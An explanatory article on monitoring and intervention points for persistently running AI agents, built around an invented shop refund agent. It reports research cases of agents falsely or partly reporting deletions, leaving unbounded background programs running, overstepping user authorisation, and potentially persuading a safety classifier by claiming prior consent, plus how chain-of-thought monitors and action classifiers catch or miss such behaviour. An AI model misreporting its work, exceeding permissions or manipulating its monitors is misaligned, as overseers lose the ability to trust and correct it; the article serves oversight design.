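# Monitoring and Intervention Points for Persistently Running AI Agents

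## What a persistently running agent is

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps its task, memory and permissions over time and acts on timers or events without a new human prompt. It might answer a company's email, chase unpaid invoices, or keep a software project on schedule for several months. It can use the same language model that answers questions in a chat window, but the software around the model is different. That software starts the model, gives it input and carries out its requests while the owner is asleep or busy.

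Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) defines persistently running agents as agents that "run indefinitely, deciding how and when to act across many sessions". OpenAI's Dot, for example, has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). These agents became consumer products in 2026. Google showed Gemini Spark in May, Meta launched Muse on 8 September and OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic presentó Claude Duet, un asistente de IA que sigue trabajando* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had activated a Muse agent within a month and a half.

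### The check that a chat contains

With an ordinary chatbot, a person types a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to type next. Every turn includes a pause before the next prompt, which works as a safeguard although nobody designed it as one. A bad answer is only text on a screen until the person acts on it, and the exchange continues only when someone who has had the chance to read the answer sends another prompt. This safeguard is weak. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably catch an AI system's errors by reviewing its outputs alone.

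Coding agents increased the number of actions an AI takes between human prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. A person therefore checked in perhaps four times while the agent took some 40 actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, where no one is there to respond to the agent, but says it makes up a substantial share of activity.

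People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and concludes that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That seems a fair reading for people who are at the keyboard anyway, as the median turn of about 45 seconds suggests these users were.

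A persistent agent does not wait for another prompt, so it won't stop just because nobody has checked its work, unless someone has designed it to.

### One cycle, step by step

Take an invented agent that handles email and refunds for a small online shop. It wakes every 30 minutes, which makes 48 wake-ups a day, and takes about 20 actions each time, which makes 960 actions a day. Around the model sits the harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its state and schedules its wake-ups. A scheduled wake-up on which the agent checks its sources and may act is a heartbeat. One heartbeat of the shop agent goes like this:

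1. At 14:00 a timer fires. An event, such as an email marked urgent, could start the same sequence at 14:10.
2. The harness loads the durable state, meaning everything that survives between runs: notes on past customers, the list of open cases, the schedule, the passwords for the mailbox and the payment service, and settings such as the refund limit.
3. The harness builds the context. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account in one call, its context window, so the harness selects the standing instructions, some of the notes and the new emails. Whatever it leaves out plays no part in the model's next choice.
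4. The model chooses an action. It writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details, for instance "look up order 1182".
5. The harness runs the tool. If the tool is a database search, nothing outside changes. If it is a refund, money leaves the shop's account.
6. The result returns to the context and the model chooses again. This inner loop repeats about 20 times, until the model finds nothing left to do or a time limit ends the run.
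7. The harness saves the state and the agent goes dormant until 14:30.

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, works in nearly this way. Its documentation page *Heartbeat* gives 30 minutes as the usual default interval. At each heartbeat, a timer triggers the harness to send the model a fixed prompt in place of a user's message. The prompt instructs the model to read a checklist, follow it strictly and leave old tasks from earlier chats alone. If the model finds nothing that needs attention, it replies with an agreed code word. By default, the harness drops that reply before it reaches the owner, though the session transcript can still contain it. An owner who sees no messages on their phone after a night therefore can't tell whether the model checked everything properly or misjudged an urgent message.

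Engineers also use "heartbeat" for a signal that a program sends to show it is still alive. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status reports between agents, uses the word this way. It recommends that the agent's main work loop send the signal, with a counter that rises only when the agent makes progress, because a separate timer could keep sending the signal after the work had frozen. The signal does not show whether the work is any good, so the shop agent could send one every minute while refunding the wrong people.

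On a busy day, emails and tool results may outgrow the context window. The harness then replaces older text with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue, a process called compaction. An instance is one running copy of the agent, and the shop might run two before Christmas. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions over a stretch of work, whether one wake-up or a month. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state from which the owner can resume or restore it. A lease is a permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. For example, the owner might allow refunds up to €100 until Friday. Drift is a gradual departure from what the owner authorised, as when an agent authorised to refund damaged goods starts to refund late parcels and, a month later, anyone who complains.

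### Existing continuously, running intermittently

The term "always-on" is slightly misleading. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* explains that such an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". This is largely to save money. Agents spend most of their time waiting for a reply, an approval or the next alarm, and an agent with its own server costs as much as the whole server even if it is dormant 99% of the time. On Cloudflare's platform, a dormant agent uses no computing power. Of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, about 100 run at any moment.

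The platform puts an agent to sleep after about two minutes without work. A web request, a call from another program, a stored alarm or an incoming email wakes it. A crash or a software update can also stop it at any point. Whatever the harness has already written to storage survives, including saved state, database entries and schedules, but variables held only in memory, running timers and requests still in flight are lost. If the platform restarts the shop agent after it has issued a refund but before it has recorded it, the agent will find an open case with no payment recorded when it next wakes, and may refund the customer twice.

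An observer can therefore monitor both the running process and the stored files. If each wake-up lasts three minutes, the shop agent runs for about two and a half hours a day. For the rest of the day there is no process to watch, only files to read, and those files largely determine what the agent will do at the next wake-up.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines always-on agents by "persistence, not literal continuous execution". An agent that runs once a day qualifies if what it kept from earlier days affects what it does today, but a program that runs continuously and wipes its state between requests does not. The survey sets three conditions: the agent keeps an identity that survives restarts, it owns lasting and changeable state, and it uses that state in later actions. When the state has consequences, the system must also be able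 to record what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted.

The definition matters because an older safety argument fails for agents that run persistently. According to Ding and colleagues, a designer can reason about one episode at a time if the agent resets after each task. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, the agent behaves well. The shop agent, however, may still refund the wrong customers because of a note it saved three weeks ago, even if today's emails are harmless and today's tool calls are all permitted. Keeping a separate record of each wake-up at least makes that history searchable. The general-purpose agent described in *Synergy* (2026) does this by turning every scheduled task into a session with its own trace and outputs. For the shop, that would mean 48 records a day.

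### Long tasks, standing duties and learning

People use "long-running" to describe agents that pose rather different problems. Some have one long task, like the project manager in Cloudflare's worked example, which tracks deadlines and assigns work for weeks or months until the project is complete. An overseer of such an agent can expect a final result and compare progress with a plan.

The shop agent has a standing duty instead. Customers will keep writing, so there is no finished product to judge and no natural date to end its permissions. Commercial products increasingly take this form. According to The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, a user can give each of Perplexity's agents a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve the user. Those rules have to replace the pause between turns in a chat, which gave the user a chance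 to step in.

An agent with either kind of job may also learn from its results, so the agent an owner approved in March may behave differently in June. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton, makes the best-known case for building such agents. They write that language models have so far worked in short episodes, in which a user asks, the agent responds, and little carries over. They want agents to have long "streams" of experience, as humans and animals do, and to adapt over months or years. One of their examples is a health agent that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and adjusts its advice to long-term trends. The adaptation may change the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or only the text that the model takes into account.

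Two features of the proposal make oversight harder. First, an agent that pursues a distant goal may take steps that bring no immediate benefit or even do short-term harm, so an overseer can tell less from a single action about whether the agent is working toward its goal. Second, the reward would come from measured effects in the world, such as profit or exam results, instead of a person's judgment of each action. If the shop rewarded its agent for reducing the number of open complaints, the agent could learn that refunds are the fastest way to close them.

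Silver and Sutton concede that autonomous action over long periods by default leaves "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene" and so demands a high bar of trust. They also claim some safety benefits. An agent that learns can adjust when hardware fails or society changes, while a fixed system would not, and it could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it. Its designers could also let the reward adapt to signs of human concern, which would gradually correct a badly chosen goal. Finally, the time needed to gain experience in the physical world, such as by running a drug trial, may slow AI's self-improvement.

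The essay offers no experiments to support these proposals, and the first two depend on human attention, which has become scarce. An agent can respond to human concern only if someone has noticed a reason for concern. A shop owner who does not know about 30 wrong refunds shows no distress. Silver and Sutton say that correcting the reward does not guarantee perfect alignment. The slowness of physical experience protects drug development much better than it protects a shop, where a refund takes seconds and customers keep writing in.

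### What an overseer has to arrange

Small error rates add up quickly at this pace. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, who said that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20 steps. His 95% is an illustration, not a measurement of current models, but the shop agent does take 20 steps per wake-up. At that accuracy, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of a faultless wake-up is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the agent averages 48 errors a day. At 99.9% accuracy, it still averages about one a day.

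Checking all 960 actions at 15 seconds each would take the owner four hours, which would largely defeat the purpose of having the agent, and it probably wouldn't work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the design problem as deciding when execution should pause for review and when it should continue, and warns that reviews get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve.

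So the owner has to choose monitoring points and intervention points. A monitoring point is a place in the agent's operation where someone or something records and judges its state or behaviour. An intervention point is a place where an overseer's decision can affect what the agent does next. The owner must observe enough to recognise an error, and a list of refunds without the emails behind them may not be enough. The owner must also observe it soon enough. If a fault begins at 20:00 and the owner reads the log at 08:00, the agent has by then woken 24 more times and taken 480 more actions. Finally, the owner must still be able to do something that helps. The owner can cancel a refund that is waiting in a queue, but can't unsend an email in which the agent apologised and promised one. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but its example of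 an irreversible action was an email to a customer, and the shop agent's job is to write those emails.

Claude Duet, Anthropic's agent for professionals and small-business owners, divides oversight between the user and an automatic classifier. It checks the user's accounts every few hours. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that the agent shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval before it sends a message or makes a payment, and that it may not move money between accounts even if the user agrees. The classifier allows or blocks other actions. The same arrangement would catch many of the shop agent's mistakes before they reached a customer, but a customer who wrote at midnight would get no answer until the owner woke up.

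## How such an agent differs from a living organism

An employer who leaves an assistant alone in a shop overnight takes for granted that the assistant will get tired, work at a human pace, be in one place at a time, and be much the same person at eight in the morning as at eight the evening before. None of this holds by default for the refund agent. It stops and starts 48 times a day, and its owner, its harness or the company that supplies its model can shorten its memory, return the agent to an earlier state, change the model or duplicate the whole agent. Each of these differences lets an overseer do something that no manager of people can do, but also removes something that such managers rely on.

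### What holds an organism together

A living body keeps its internal variables within limits, a process called homeostasis. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as negative feedback: when a variable such as temperature, blood glucose or water balance leaves its narrow range, the body acts to bring it back. The body can also adjust in advance. For example, blood pressure rises briefly as a person stands up, which prevents fainting.

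The processes that keep an organism alive cannot stop for long. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, explains that cells continually rebuild their own material and boundary, whereas a car factory does not produce itself. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A brain's upkeep is also hard to separate from its other work. According to a study that Seth cites, some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A brain therefore has no software that someone could copy and run elsewhere, while a computer program gives the same result on any suitable machine and can outlast each machine it runs on. Seth uses this contrast in an argument about consciousness, but the contrast does not depend on that argument.

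The need to maintain a body affects how an organism behaves, which is the important point for supervision. A tired cashier slows down. A person who touches a hot pan feels pain and pulls their hand away, and someone who ignores every such signal may die. Kadambi and her co-authors call the monitoring of one's own bodily state "internal embodiment". In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, she describes the body as "a kind of built-in safety system" because it registers when a person is uncertain or depleted. Marco Iacoboni, a senior co-author, says that current AI systems have no persistent internal state that regulates how they behave over time.

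That last claim is too broad for a persistent agent, which does keep state. The shop agent has weeks of notes, but they don't make its 900th action of the day any harder than its first.

The safety part of the argument is still a hypothesis. The researchers' example is about perception. They showed several models a few dots arranged like a person in motion, and one model described the dots as a constellation. When they rotated the picture by 20 degrees, even the best models failed. This is evidence of a gap in perception, but it doesn't tell us whether a model with something like fatigue would issue fewer wrong refunds. Exhausted people also make many mistakes. But the body reliably slows people down without anyone having to design that limit, and colleagues can often see the signs.

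### Five breaks in continuity

| Break | What continues | What is lost | What the overseer gains | What the overseer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | Files, schedule, credentials | The running process | A pause that does the agent no harm | A worker whose condition is visible |
| Compaction | The model, the files, a summary | Whatever the summary leaves out | A known moment at which to compare old text with new | Confidence that earlier instructions still apply |
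| Restart from saved state | Everything in the checkpoint | Everything since the checkpoint | Exact inspection and replay | A memory that matches what has happened outside |
| Replacement of the model | Notes, tasks, permissions | The old model's habits | A comparison of two models on the same state | A track record that predicts behaviour |
| Copying | Notes and tasks, often credentials, in every copy | Uniqueness | A spare copy to test | A single body to restrain |

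Dormancy is harmless to the agent because a computation depends only on the order of its steps. Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the computation would be the same. The shop owner can switch the agent off on Friday and find the same files on Monday, with no hunger or injury to make up for. But circumstances can change while the agent is off. A customer who was owed €60 on Friday may have recovered it through her bank on Sunday, and an agent that resumes Friday's task list without checking will pay her again. A dormant agent also needs almost no upkeep, so nobody is forced to decide whether it should still exist, and one that its owner forgot about in March may still hold a working payment password in October.

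Compaction abruptly changes the text on which the model bases its next action, even though the process may never stop. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, notes that OpenClaw users describe a sharp break rather than gradual forgetting: the agent works well, then asks about something it settled an hour ago. Menon contrasts this with the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not form new memories and whose experience reset to 1945 every few minutes. Jimmie could still perform tasks he had learned and respond to music and religious services. Menon argues that a person's identity rests on several systems, so one can fail without destroying the rest, whereas an agent depends on a single store of text.

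The comparison is useful, but Menon overstates it. An agent that loses all its notes can still write a polite email and look up an order, because those abilities are in the model's weights. It loses what was particular to this shop, such as the owner's instruction to ask before refunding a customer for the third time. The agent's emails would still be fluent and wouldn't reveal the loss. Menon relies on users' accounts and theory, and he doesn't measure how often compaction causes such failures.

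An overseer's greatest advantage over a manager of people is the ability to restart an agent from a saved state, because this allows experiments. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that used saved states of two agents, one with an authoritarian persona, and ran all four combinations of persona and memory. Over nine checkpoints, the hybrids, which had one agent's persona and the other's memory, differed measurably from the reference agents. A manager cannot give one employee another's memories to find out whether memory or temperament caused a decision. But replay depends on the archive, and random server errors had left gaps in the checkpoint series, including one series that lacked two of its twelve checkpoints.

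Replay is also limited by the model itself. *Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) explains that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. One rerun therefore can't show why the agent refunded a particular customer. If the owner suspects that a certain note prompted the refund, a better test is to run the saved state against a simulated payment service, 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, and compare how often the agent issues the refund.

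A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) suggests that restoring only part of an agent's state may not restore its behaviour. The agent began with a self-description that emphasised caution and openness about uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The experimenter then restored the cautious description but kept the memories. The agent remained more decisive than it had been at the start, and its behaviour fitted the restored description poorly. The test was preliminary and used one small model, with a larger model grading its answers. It still suggests that if the shop owner restores an instruction to check every claim but leaves three weeks of notes that favour fast refunds, the agent may go on refunding too quickly.

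When an agent's model is replaced, the new model reads the same records. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then replaced its model and harness together, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and finally moved its chat from Slack to Telegram. Digital fingerprints of the identity and memory files matched throughout, and 22 old task numbers survived. In a separate supervised series, five agents carried a small arithmetic problem from Codex to Muse and back. All five finished it correctly at the first attempt, as did five comparison agents that were not moved.

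The files survived and simple tasks could continue, but Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards. Adding three numbers would be unlikely to reveal that it had become more generous in handling complaints. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) offers a benchmark for whether an installed agent keeps to its identity across fresh conversations, which is closer to what an owner needs to know. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) more directly examines whether an agent still complies with its instructions when only the model changes. According to the paper, no earlier study had tested this. It also cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially from one version to the next, so an owner may get a different model without requesting it. Three months of good decisions under the old model are then weaker evidence of how the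 agent will decide under the new one.

Copying leaves two or more agents with the same past. If the shop starts a second instance before Christmas, both begin with identical notes and diverge with the first email that only one of them handles. If both pick up the same complaint, the customer may get two refunds. The owner can also test a copy by giving it fake money and difficult customers and watching what it does. Menon points out that whatever an agent has learned and written to storage passes directly to the next one, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. A bad shortcut also passes to every copy made after the agent has saved it. If the owner stops one copy, the others keep running, and finding them is a separate task.

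### Which thing to monitor

The instruction "watch the assistant" is clear when the assistant is human, but for the shop agent it could mean watching the model, one running instance, the durable state, or the authorised line of states and runs that began when the owner set the agent up.

In their essay, Perrier and Bennett distinguish two properties that a body normally supplies together. Continuity means that an agent keeps its identity within one session or run, and persistence means that the identity carries over from one run to another. They argue that neither is guaranteed in language model agents, because the model keeps no record of earlier exchanges and small changes of wording can alter its output. They write that human identity rests on a physical body and a unified mind, and a corporation's identity on stable institutions such as the law. The shop owner can check continuity by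 reading one whole wake-up to see whether the agent sticks to its plan across 20 actions, but has to compare several wake-ups to check persistence.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) scores an agent's persistence. An examiner asks the agent at each restart who it is and what it is trying to do, then averages the similarity between consecutive answers. A score near 1 means the agent describes itself consistently, but this method can miss slow drift. If the agent's account of its job shifts a little every day, from refunding damaged goods to keeping customers happy, each answer will closely resemble the one before and the score will stay high. The owner would do better to compare every answer with the original authorisation.

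Even a stable answer may be little evidence of how the agent will act. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between talking like a stable self and being organised like one. They ask whether everything that should govern a decision is present when the agent makes it, or whether each part merely appears at some point during the period under study. Suppose the rule "ask before refunding more than €100" is in the shop agent's context at its third action but is lost in compaction at its tenth. At the fifteenth, the agent reads a claim for €140. A log of the whole wake-up contains both the rule and the claim, but the model never had both in its context at once. Perrier and Bennett propose scores that can detect this, provided that the harness records the model's context at each step.

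Lawyers need to know whom to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and a group of small, cheap agents, and one of these systems authorises a connection through a defence contractor's network. By the time the police arrive, the small agents no longer exist. It is unclear how many AI actors were involved. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

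Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every action to a human or organisation that can answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give the right one an incentive to behave. To provide both, they propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, whose acts would have legal force only if they carried its digital certificate. Thin identity doesn't require a theory of what an agent is, and a shop can arrange much of it today by giving the agent its own payment account under the owner's name. Thick identity depends on a prediction that AIs in control of such companies will share power only with AIs that have the same goals, because otherwise they would lose money and computing power. The argument is coherent, but nobody has yet observed such companies.

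Thin identity matters in part because an agent's public name is a poor substitute for a stable identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which an agent can easily abandon its identity and create a new one. If no verified person or firm is linked to the name, a bad reputation may do the agent little harm, and the threat of one may not keep it honest.

Zhao and Zhao offer the most practical rule for a running system, which is that copying memory does not copy authority. Two copies can hold the same notes and answer every question about themselves identically, but only one is the authorised successor. Their software enforces this with a generation number. To move an agent, it stops the old run and raises the number, saves and checks the state, loads it on the new machine, and only then lets the new run take over. Components that check the number refuse work from any process with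 an older one. Zhao and Zhao also deliberately killed a worker process before it could reply. A second worker finished the task from the checkpoint, and the software rejected a reply that carried the first attempt's code.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) applies a similar idea to each change of state, defining continuity as an unbroken, authorised line of accepted states on a single branch. Each new state starts as a proposal, which the system may commit, reject, quarantine or defer. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) adds a way to check whether the records support a given change. An overseer does not need a claim about personal identity in the philosophical sense, and both papers avoid making one.

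The rule about authority describes what ought to count, but a payment service may not apply it. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that remote services such as Slack do not check their generation numbers, and that their protection does not cover a detached copy with working credentials. If both copies of the shop agent have the payment password, both can send money, whichever one the owner regards as real. The service itself has to refuse the wrong copy, for example because the owner has cancelled its password. An authorised line of states can also go wrong. The shop agent could refund everyone who complains even if every change to its notes was properly approved.

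So none of the four candidates is enough alone. A model's general record is a poor guide to its behaviour in one shop, since the same weights can support quite different characters, as *The Pando Problem* argues with the example of a helpful assistant and a sneaky one. The instance does the acting and the owner can halt it, but it may last only three minutes. The durable state carries mistakes forward and can be read at any time, but it looks identical in two copies. The owner can use the authorised line to tell which copy should be acting and who allowed it to. *The Artificial Self* likewise concludes that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

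For oversight, the sensible choice is to file everything under the authorised line and attach the other three to each action. An entry for an €80 refund at 14:10 would name the shop's refund agent, the model version, the version of the notes and the instance. If both instances start issuing wrong refunds after a new version of the notes, the owner should check the notes first. If the wrong refunds start on the day the supplier changed the model and the notes are unchanged, the model is the more likely cause.

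### Sleep, forgetting and engineered continuity

Organisms also have inactive periods, which weakens the contrast with an agent. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and a shop with a human assistant also leaves midnight emails unanswered. A few organisms come close to real dormancy. For example, a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out almost completely and revive years later.

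People also forget. Ding and colleagues point to a replication of the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus first measured in the nineteenth century, and to the distinction between memory for events and memory for facts. A person often remembers a fact but forgets where it came from. An agent can lose a source in the same way if its summary keeps "this customer is reliable" but leaves out the emails that supported the judgment. The agent may have an advantage here, because a harness can store the emails and link them to the note, while a person who has forgotten a source may never recover it.

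Replacing an agent's model is more like a change of staff than a change in a person. A company stays the same when a new clerk takes over the files, and its customers may not notice. But a clerk's handover usually takes days and leaves time for questions, while an agent can switch to a new model at its next heartbeat.

Engineers can also add much of the missing continuity by fixing the model version, storing full transcripts and allowing only one authorised run at a time. They can limit the agent to ten refunds an hour, which slows it at least as reliably as fatigue slows a cashier. The UCLA researchers want to go further and give AI systems lasting internal signals for uncertainty, processing load and confidence. Some experimenters already build agents around set points for signals like these.

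Intermittent work, forgetting and changes of character are therefore differences of degree, but two other differences remain. First, an agent's state is data. Anyone who can save it exactly, inspect it and restore it can also copy it, so an owner can't keep the benefits of replay and rule out duplicates by design. Second, every limit added to an agent is a setting. A person can't remove their need for sleep, but an owner in a hurry can raise an agent's limit from ten refunds an hour to a thousand in a few seconds. If the limit is stored with the rest of the agent's state, the owner can also remove it accidentally by restoring a checkpoint from before it existed.

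## Where in the agent's loop to observe it

A limit of ten refunds an hour caps the damage a faulty agent can do, but it doesn't show the shop owner whether those refunds were correct. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that limits depend on someone being able to predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted.

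Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, separates logging tools, which collect data for later inspection, from software that can change an agent's input or stop it while it is still working. For the shop, that is the difference between reading about a wrong refund at 08:00 and holding it at 02:00. The agent's cycle offers seven monitoring points, in roughly this order:

| Monitoring point | What it shows | What it misses | Can the owner still prevent the harm? |
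|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming events | What started the run, and who sent it | What the agent will do in response | Yes, by holding the message back |
| Stated reasoning | The apparent aim, sometimes before any action reveals it | Reasons the model doesn't write down | Yes, if the harness waits for the check |
| Proposed tool calls | The exact action, amount and recipient | Whether the facts behind the action are true | Yes |
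| Tool results | What the tool returned | Whether the outside world matches the reply | Only for the actions that follow |
| Writes to durable state | What later runs will inherit | How a later run will use it | Yes, until a later run acts on it |
| Spending and time | Loops, stalls and unusual volume | A wrong action at the usual cost | Only for the rest of the work |
| Effects in the outside world | What actually happened | Why it happened | No, only repair is possible |

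### Before the agent acts

A record of incoming events helps the owner interpret what an agent does next. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two agents that seemed stuck in an endless exchange of messages. Their owner panicked and took one down, then learned that a person had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. A log of what triggered each message would have shown the person's involvement. Incoming text can also contain hostile instructions. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the danger depends on the channel (workspace files, email or web pages) and the harness, as well as the model.

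The next monitoring point is the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they choose an action, and a monitor can read these before the harness runs the tool. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to this text and reports that access helped where an agent revealed a side task in its reasoning but showed no sign of it in its tool calls. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from tests on small research models, where monitors that could read only the final output detected much less than monitors that could read the reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning openly linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the answer didn't mention the link. These examples were written answers, not refunds, so the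 gap may be larger or smaller for a shop agent.

Reasoning is an unreliable source, though, because it may be unavailable or may not reflect what determined the action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even readable, faithful reasoning helps only if the monitor can recognise harm in it.

An agent's account of its own actions can mislead the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that allows or blocks risky actions before they run. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its own actions because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool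 results back in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

A sensible setup uses two monitors, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't. Anthropic calls them complementary because the first can catch a bad plan behind harmless-looking actions, and the second can catch a bad action regardless of what the agent wrote about it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites related evidence that three different monitors beat three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4 with equal computing power.

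A proposed tool call is the last point at which the owner can prevent a payment rather than try to recover it. A reference monitor is software that sits between an agent and its tools, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes how it works. Let s be the parts of the current state that the rules depend on, and t the tool call that the agent proposes. The monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). It then applies a policy Π, which returns Allow or Block for that state.

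Suppose the owner caps refunds at €500 a day and the agent has already paid out €430 that day. A refund of €80 would bring the total, s′, to €510, so the monitor blocks it, although €80 is an ordinary amount. Because the monitor keeps a running total, it can enforce a rule about many actions while examining only the current one.

A formula like this can't decide whether a customer deserves a refund, so a person or a model has to judge. Anthropic's results give some idea of how often a model gets such judgments wrong. Its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from the company's internal use, which would mean about four wrongly blocked actions a day at the shop agent's pace. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though that is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly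 concluded that the user had consented.

People did far worse in a later experiment. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

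The shop would have to adapt this design. The classifier compares each action with the messages a Claude Code user types, but overnight the shop agent has only its standing instructions. Whether a refund is right also depends on the customer's email and the order record, which the classifier doesn't receive because they arrive as tool results. The harness could check some of this by looking up the order itself and confirming the price before it passes the refund on.

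### After the tool has run

Anthropic uses a separate monitor to scan each tool result before the agent reads it. The monitor adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The tool has already run by then, so the check protects only later actions. A result can also be true but incomplete. For example, "request accepted" from a payment service may mean only that the service has received the request, and the payment can still fail an hour later.

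Writes to durable state need a check because later runs will act on them. These writes include notes, summaries, schedules and background programs. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher asked an agent to keep watch on a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the task was finished, but a list of running programs and scheduled jobs would have shown that the work was still going on.

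Measuring spending and time is easy and requires no judgment about content. Cruz proposes that the harness respond to rising cost and delay during the run, rather than leave them for a monthly report. These measures catch fast loops better than slow ones. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At under 7,000 tokens a day, it would probably not have triggered an alarm for sudden spikes, but an end date on the task would have stopped it. Storage can also run out without a warning from the agent. In another test, an email server stopped working after ten messages with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the agent had not told its owner about the growing load. Measuring spending and time would also miss a wrong refund of €80, which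 takes no more computing time than a correct one.

The last monitoring point is the outside world, meaning the shop's bank account, the folder of sent emails and the customers who write back. The owner can no longer prevent the agent's actions at this point, but it is the only place to check whether the earlier records are true.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

*Agents of Chaos* shows that relying on an agent's own daily report of what it did can go badly wrong. In the study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw and had persistent memory, email accounts, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines.

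In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a more drastic step, it reset its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there, because the reset had removed the agent's access to the mailbox without deleting anything in it.

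Another agent report was partly true. After a complaint about privacy, the agent claimed to have deleted several researchers' names. It had removed them from its memory files, but they remained in the conversation in its context, and a second researcher noticed that it still recognised one of the people. The same agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding and then answered the next person who wrote.

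Shapira and colleagues warn that such reports create a false record that both people and machines may rely on. The risk is greater when the agent reads its own records. If the shop agent mistakenly writes "refund cancelled" in its notes at 14:00 when the cancellation has failed, the model will read at 14:30 that the case is closed.

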